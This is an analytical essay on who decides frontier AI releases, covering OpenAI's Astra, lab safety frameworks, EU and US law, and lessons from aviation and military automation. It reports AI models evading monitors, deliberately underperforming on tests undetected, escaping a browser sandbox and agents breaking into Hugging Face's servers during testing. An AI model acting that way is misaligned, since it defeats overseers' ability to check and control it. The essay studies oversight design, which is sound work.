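OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. The chief executive or a designate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without it. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". Its position is similar to that of NASA's chief engineer in 2006, who advised against a launch and was overruled. It has far less power than the independent authority that the Columbia board had wanted.

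The board committee is the real check on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He left the committee in September 2024, so he no longer reviews his own decisions. But OpenAI can release a model without waiting for the committee's approval. If the committee later reverses the decision, OpenAI can withdraw the model from its servers but cannot undo what people have already done with it.

Astra tested this arrangement harder than any earlier model had. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes results from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before publication. By 1 September OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level, and had decided that its safeguards were good enough for release.

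OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence for both conclusions. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test on 20 recent software vulnerabilities. In another assessment, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. On safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further layers of monitoring to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

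In its three announcements about Astra, OpenAI did not say who judged that this was enough, whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed, or whether the board committee reviewed the decision.

It is also slightly unclear who was in charge of the testing. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that different senior staff are responsible for different dangers. This gives each question to a specialist, as deference to expertise recommends, but somebody still has to combine the answers. OpenAI had failed to do that in early July, when one team knew about the agents'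 message board and the team handling the incident did not.

### What OpenAI wrote down and whom it told

OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels, with some limits for sensitive information. This is useful because an engineer who knows a test was flawed can find out whether the group relied on it.

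OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also told the public that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions in ordinary use. Still, its ability to do badly on tests undetected was important to disclose, because the first stage of the release process depends on tests.

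OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. The company's Preparedness Framework does not guarantee outside evaluation. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available, and it may redact what it publishes.

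### Rules that their author can change

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had no such standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra seems to have reached it before the update. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was still preparing the next version, and the announcements of 1 and 3 September mention no new one.

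OpenAI slowed down but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. This may be a fair reading of "halt", because until September the company had only failed to rule out that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI wrote the rule, set the standard while the release was pending, and then judged that the model met it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the standard determined the release date or the reverse.

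When the framework came out, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it clearly better than the old version but pointed out this weakness, complaining that it generally gave no level of assurance for the safeguards and so was not much of a commitment. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Any competent evaluator could have checked compliance if it had instead required that no more than one in a hundred attempts get past all the layers of safeguards together.

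OpenAI decides on changes to the framework in the same way as it decides on releases. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designate decides. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must then say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are a sensible limit if one reckless company prompts the change, but they would be less reassuring if several companies each lowered their safeguards in response to the others.

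### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* assigns the corresponding decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Requiring the officer's approval helps only if the officer is willing to refuse it. A February 2026 revision also committed Anthropic to regular risk reports, which outside reviewers examine in some circumstances.

Anthropic's more unusual feature is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the trustees may not directly hold company stock, and the trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The trust can change who supervises the chief executive. This power is strong but slow, and badly suited to stopping a particular release, because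 the trustees would have to hear about the problem, conclude that the board was handling it wrongly, and replace directors before the model went out.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns such decisions to internal governance bodies. The February 2025 version named several councils as examples, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence. A council can bring together more kinds of expertise than one executive, but it is harder to hold to account because each member can say they went along with the majority. Google DeepMind also says it aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, which leaves the company to judge when a risk is serious.

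METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers usually promise both internal and external oversight in their policies. Under all three companies' policies, however, outsiders can advise, test or criticise, but only the company decides whether to release a model.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not specify the framework's thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on how a company should organise itself. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

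OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of duties. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. The new framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. For each model, OpenAI must record why the remaining risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. The FAA would have benefited from a list of such conditions for the 737 MAX, whose safety depended on pilots reacting within four seconds.

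The EU code asks signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models:

- A board committee or similar body oversees how the company manages the risk.
- Executives own the risks that come from their part of the business, such as research or products.
- A senior person supports and monitors this work, and must not also run the research or product business that creates the risk.
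- Somebody such as a head of internal audit checks that the whole arrangement works.

This comes close to Thompson's proposal to name in advance the people responsible for correcting an organisation's defects. OpenAI assigns oversight in Europe to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI does not explain whether that board could keep a model off the European market after the chief executive in California had approved it. If the board could not, it would be accountable for a decision it had no power to change.

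Under the code, companies should also promote a healthy risk culture, in which leaders set an example, staff are free to challenge decisions, and pay does not reward excessive risk-taking. One suggested measure is to survey staff anonymously on whether they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. Asking staff these questions is much better than asking executives whether they have a good culture, as the optimistic self-ratings of American children's hospitals showed. A company will learn less from the survey if staff doubt that it is anonymous.

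New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 at the start of that year. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the state deadlines, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | Left to the developer's judgement | Independent source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Which risks are acceptable, and most of the testing | Outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or nobody qualified is available; reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
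| EU AI Act | Most of the documents that regulators read | The Commission's own evaluations; alerts from a scientific panel |
| California's SB 53 | The content of the safety framework | Incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | The content of the safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The content of the safety framework | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

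Incident reports are less independent of the developer than they look, because it can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, then said so publicly within a day, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have led to earlier disclosure.

It is doubtful that SB 53 required a report. The law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in injured nobody, and whether it met the other criteria is open to dispute. OpenAI seems to recognise the gap. Chris Lehane is its chief global affairs officer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says developers, including OpenAI, should have to notify any organisation whose systems their models break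 into during development or testing.

Whistleblowers can tell a government what a company has not reported, or has reported misleadingly. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not give them a general right to discuss the company's work with outside researchers. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed this autumn say that their contacts with outside researchers were part of the reason. Even if they are right, a law of this kind might not have helped them.

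Audits should find more, but only if the auditor may question the framework itself. An auditor who only checked compliance would have had no reason to object to the power of OpenAI's chief executive to release a Critical model. The law could require the auditor to say whether the evidence supports the conclusion. That job is harder, and it needs qualified people who do not depend on the developer for most of their income. California's AB 1405, which had passed the legislature when Lehane endorsed it in September, would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.

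New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Does European law cover a test?

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict the model's access to the market. Independent experts on a scientific panel can alert the Commission if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can therefore act without waiting for the developer to report a problem, although the panel will often know little about an unreleased model.

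The first large test of these powers may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both companies disclosed break-ins by their AI agents. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. On a plain reading, that includes internal evaluations of unreleased models. The exemption also makes sense, because researchers would do fewer dangerous-capability tests if each one exposed the company to a fine.

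The argument is weaker than it first appears. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and although OpenAI did not intend its July test to be a real-world test, it involved Hugging Face's real servers. If any of the models involved was already on sale, the company would also struggle to argue that the activity took place before the model reached the market. And companies that signed the code of practice agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

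If the lawyers are right, the EU can scrutinise a model closely once the developer starts selling it but has much less power before that. Close scrutiny would then miss some of the most serious incidents of the year, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test and OpenAI's September incident happened in training. SB 53 covers part of the gap, but it also relies on information from the developer. It requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

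### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

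The rule on licences is defensible. Few people are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and a slow licensing process could keep out some of the best. But if evaluators don't have to pass any test of competence or independence, a developer could look for a lenient one. Lehane supports a Californian bill, SB 813, under which the state would designate qualified independent organisations, although he would prefer Congress to set the standards for them.

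The court test is harder to defend. It protects developers from an official who blocks a model out of ignorance or political hostility, and it forces the government to produce evidence. But most of that evidence would be on the developer's computers. OpenAI did not know in mid-July that its agents were attacking another company, and a government lawyer would have known less. By the time anyone can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it. NASA's managers put the same burden of proof on the engineers who wanted photographs of Columbia's wing, even though the engineers needed those photographs to meet it.

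A better rule would require the developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, and let the government delay the release if the evidence has a serious gap. The government would then need to understand the evidence but not produce all of it. Officials could still abuse this power, so the delay should be short unless a court extends it.

### How much to defer to the developer

Developers have a strong argument that outsiders cannot easily test their models. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker might draw out the same capabilities. An outsider who has only the public version could badly underestimate what the model can do. The developer also knows how it trained the model and which odd results it has seen. Giving all this to an evaluator creates a risk that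 somebody will steal it.

This is an argument for giving evaluators secure access, but it does not show that developers should judge the results alone. Critics object that a company whose revenue depends on a release chooses the tests, interprets the scores and decides whether the safeguards are adequate. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much the same for the 737 MAX, but the agency at least had the legal power to refuse to certify the aircraft.

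The two sides are closer than they may appear. Lehane writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks, and he wants public standards and independent verification instead. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. Companies sometimes support general principles and then oppose the details, so their response to the wording of particular bills is better evidence of what they will accept.

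OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. The pilot has protocols for disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods and publication. This greater access addresses much of the complaint that outsiders know too little, but Thompson's worry about dependence remains because OpenAI chose the assessors. A law could keep the same arrangement but have a public body choose the assessors and guarantee their access.

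Such a law need not slow releases much. OpenAI warned the public about Astra 27 days before releasing it and spent most of that time strengthening and testing the safeguards. A public evaluator with full access from the first day could have examined the same evidence in parallel and given the board committee its assessment before the release.

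## When the best-informed party is a machine

On the night of 1 July 2002, an airliner and a cargo plane collided above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. An air traffic controller had told the airliner's crew to descend, but an automatic voice in their cockpit told them to climb, based on better information than the controller had. If decisions should go to whoever has the best information, the crew should have followed the machine.

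### The last minute over Überlingen

The voice came from a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, at high altitude the system issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before that point, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and get ready, and a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", at about 35 seconds. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate their advice.

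The airliner, a Russian Tupolev, was flying to Barcelona, and the cargo plane, a Boeing 757, to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. A controller in Zurich was handling them alone while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus on a second screen. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident report, found that maintenance work had disabled a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know the warning was disabled. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

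| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear |
| 5 | The Tupolev's copilot says, "It says 'climb'" |

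The copilot had no assigned duties on that flight. He had already questioned the descent once, and the commander had replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. He saw the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had dealt with the danger and went back to the Airbus. The BFU concluded that his instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted too. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead.

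Both crews did what their airlines had trained them to do. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, and the manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. The Boeing's operator trained its pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. Conflicting instructions had already nearly caused a collision seventeen months earlier, when a controller mixed up the flight numbers of two Japan Air Lines jets and one crew followed him instead of TCAS.

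### Why pilots can follow the machine

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the rules for international flying, strengthened its procedures with effect from November 2003. Under ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They should deviate no more than necessary. Once the conflict is over, they return to the controller's clearance and report this. Until then, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.

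So everyone knows when the decision moves and when it comes back, without having to work out in half a minute whether the machine or the controller is better informed.

Settling this in advance is safe because the decision depends on the other aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed, all of which TCAS measures. The controller's screen could not have shown the Boeing descending until 20 seconds before the collision. The two TCAS units also coordinate with each other, and a controller who does not know their advice cannot coordinate with them. An unnecessary manoeuvre usually changes an aircraft's altitude by only a few hundred feet. Pilots can still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about stalling, wind shear or the ground take precedence.

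The rule covers very little of flying. TCAS does not choose routes or put aircraft in order for landing, and pilots must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. TCAS also does not issue resolution advisories close to the ground. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but the aircraft was too low for a resolution advisory, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The NTSB has since asked the FAA to study whether it can safely lower the altitude limit.

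Pilots often fail to follow the rule even where it applies. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) used radar data from nine million flight hours in Europe's busiest airspace. A resolution advisory occurred about once in 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every eight years. Eight seconds after an advisory, crews were following it correctly in 38 per cent of cases and moving in the opposite direction in 34 per cent. For advisories that lasted at least twelve seconds, 55 per cent of responses were correct by the twelve-second point.

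These figures probably make pilots look somewhat worse than they are, because turning a climb into a descent can take more than eight seconds. Two-thirds of the advisories only called for the aircraft to level off, and in busy airspace such advisories often occur when controllers have already kept the aircraft properly apart. A pilot who can see that may think the advice unnecessary. But Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs*, added a method that allowed for reaction time and still found many incorrect responses. They also confirmed that following the advice increased the vertical distance between the aircraft. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot as part of the remedy.

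### The Vincennes

In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes also acted against accurate information from a machine. On 3 July the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes after the ship detected the plane, the captain decided to fire. All 290 people on the plane died.

The ship's Aegis system showed the aircraft climbing. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), a crew member tracking it repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that it was descending towards the ship. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed this on without checking the screen in front of him. He later said he knew these people were reliable and had "no reason to doubt them".

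The captain of the Vincennes trusted skilled subordinates he had worked with, as the carrier studies seem to recommend. But on the carriers, several people listened to the same reports and spoke up if something was wrong. The captain had removed a check on the reports by moving his best air-defence officer to a different position and replacing that officer with an inexperienced one.

Trusting the machine would have corrected the altitude reports, but it would not have settled whether to fire. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and an operator had labelled the Airbus a fighter after picking up a military signal that may have come from another aircraft at the airport. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the reported altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, but General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent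 might have been pivotal.

### Who should run automated weapons

Dietterich reports the defence analyst Paul Scharre's conclusion in *Army of None* (2018) that autonomous weapons can be safe only if a high-reliability organisation uses them. The Vincennes case supports this as a minimum requirement, since a crew with better habits of cross-checking would probably have noticed that the aircraft was climbing.

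High reliability may not be enough. Carrier crews become reliable by landing aircraft thousands of times, but they cannot practise a real battle that way. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the crew of the Vincennes experienced combat for the first time that morning.

A well-run crew may also receive a faulty weapon. *Machine Failing* (2024) objects that research on high-reliability organisations starts only once a military system is in service, after contractors have made most of the decisions that affect safety. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the system for so long without restarting it. The soldiers did not know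 about the fault, so better discipline could not have corrected it.

Patriot also shows the danger of trusting a machine too much. CNAS (2017), an American think tank, recounts that in 2003 the system shot down a US Navy F-18 and a British Tornado, which it had misclassified as an incoming missile. Crews would still have shot down the Tornado under a rule of always following the machine, and the Iranian airliner under a rule of always trusting each other.

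### Machines that write code and watch each other

TCAS handles one question for about half a minute, whereas AI models now do large parts of the work of the companies that build them. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on an October securities filing. In the third quarter, the amount of code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate relied partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

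At the new rate, an engineer who personally read all the code would have less than 11 minutes to check an amount that would have taken an engineer in 2024 an eight-hour day to write. Volume is a crude measure, because some code is routine and engineers can use tools and other models to review it, though they are then relying on a second machine to judge the first.

OpenAI does this on a large scale with its automated investigators. This is sensible because nobody could read all the agents' records, but it means people see mainly what the investigators pass on. Two models trained in similar ways may also miss the same things, in which case they would be no more independent than the bomber and the radar station at Thule.

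### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A supervisor can err by accepting bad advice from an AI model or by rejecting good advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested the first error in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT for each case. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, and the others scored 84.9 per cent.

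The trial was small and used written cases rather than patients. Its result is still discouraging, because the doctors had recently learned to look for such errors and were free to ignore the suggestions.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, reports the opposite error in an earlier experiment with 180 radiologists and an AI tool that was more accurate than about two-thirds of them. Seeing the tool's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same X-ray.

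Telling people to trust AI more would help the radiologists and harm the doctors. People need to know when its advice is good, but for most of the work AI now does, nobody can specify this as precisely as engineers can for TCAS.

Supervisors may also get worse at their job over time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. But if the finding holds up, a doctor who has relied on AI for a few months may be a weaker check on it.

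### The moral crumple zone

When a partly automated system fails, people often blame the human closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

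The Zurich controller suffered an extreme version of this. In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision killed him. Three months later, the German investigators published their report, which described the staffing, the maintenance work and the contradictory rules on TCAS. In 2007 a Swiss court also held others responsible, convicting four other employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide.

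The steering console on the USS John S. McCain is a milder example. *Machine Failing* recounts that the Navy first blamed the crew for the 2017 collision, although its own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its users. A court martial could try the captain and a chief petty officer, but not the contractor's designers.

People close to a machine can still be at fault. The air-defence officer on the Vincennes had the correct altitude on the screen in front of him and could have checked it in a second or two. General Crist sent him a letter of censure for not checking, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody in the Navy faced discipline. A fair forum would ask what information the person had, how much time they had to use it, and whether they could have acted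 differently. By those criteria, the officer bore more responsibility than the controller, who could not have known what TCAS had advised until it was almost too late.

### What a signature is worth

Many people would respond to these problems by requiring a human to approve each step an AI system takes. Approval is supposed to stop bad steps and make somebody answerable for the rest. If the approver cannot follow the system's reasoning, they will stop few bad steps but still be answerable. A company could create a moral crumple zone this way without intending to.

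Human approval is more useful when it depends on questions people can answer. An engineer may not understand why an agent proposes a change to a piece of software, but can see that the change would give the agent access to the internet. A company would probably get more protection from reviewing a few requests, made when an agent is about to gain new access or do something irreversible, than from approving hundreds a day that nobody has time to read.

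People can also trust some results without following the reasoning. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line. But it checks only that the conclusion follows, so somebody still has to understand the statement being proved well enough to know it is the one they wanted.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to make sure that authors understand their own work. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but one author of each paper must explain it in a video. The committee also limits each author to five submissions and makes these public under their names. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as each of the two previous conferences received.

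The rule fits Bovens's definition of accountability well, because people who cannot explain their work cannot properly answer for it. But it is fairly easy to evade, since an author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and reviewers cannot interrupt a video with questions. A live examination would be a better test but take far more of the reviewers' time. AI developers have fewer major decisions to examine than STOC has papers, so they could require whoever approves a model's release to explain the safety argument in person, without notes, to someone who has looked for flaws in it.

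### A machine that can stop the work

Dietterich proposes that an AI system should be able to halt operations when it detects overconfidence or hubris in the human team. This would give machines some authority over people.

Financial markets already let machines stop the work, though for much simpler reasons. In 2012 a new automated trading system at Knight Capital began buying high and selling low. Nobody had installed a way to switch it off, and it lost the firm $460 million in 45 minutes, as Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, by contrast, an automatic safeguard in Chicago halted trading in one kind of contract for five seconds, and prices soon recovered. American exchanges now halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays outside a set band for more than fifteen seconds.

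Hubris is harder to measure than a price band. Suppose that one shift in 1,000 is dangerously overconfident, and that a monitor detects 90 per cent of those shifts but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would then cause about 55 needless halts for every useful one. That might be acceptable if each halt lasts a few minutes, but a team that has been wrongly flagged as overconfident 55 times will look for a way to turn the monitor off. Dietterich's proposal would work better if the monitor started with things people can check, such as a skipped test or a crew that has worked too long without sleep. It could report signs of overconfidence to a supervisor instead of halting work.

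A power to stop, like the one sailors have on a carrier's flight deck, is usually safer to give than a power to proceed. But this is true only when there is a safe state to stop in. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A US defence research official told Scharre that "there's no 'time out' in the military". A missile-defence battery that shuts down under attack, for example, leaves people unprotected.

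Pilots obey TCAS when it advises them to climb or descend, although it has no power to stop anything. Obeying is safe because the advice is narrow, brief and easy to reverse. MCAS on the 737 MAX, by contrast, could push the nose down repeatedly without a pilot's consent. Whether a machine has authority to stop or to proceed therefore matters less than how much harm its mistakes can do before somebody corrects them.

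A machine that is allowed to halt any project indefinitely can also decide which one goes ahead by halting all the others. The stock exchanges avoid this by making most halts short and automatic. An AI developer could let its monitors pause a job at once, as OpenAI does, but require a named person to review the pause within a fixed time and decide whether to restart. The developer should not let a model halt efforts to correct, retrain or switch off that model, because stopping them could be more dangerous than letting them continue.
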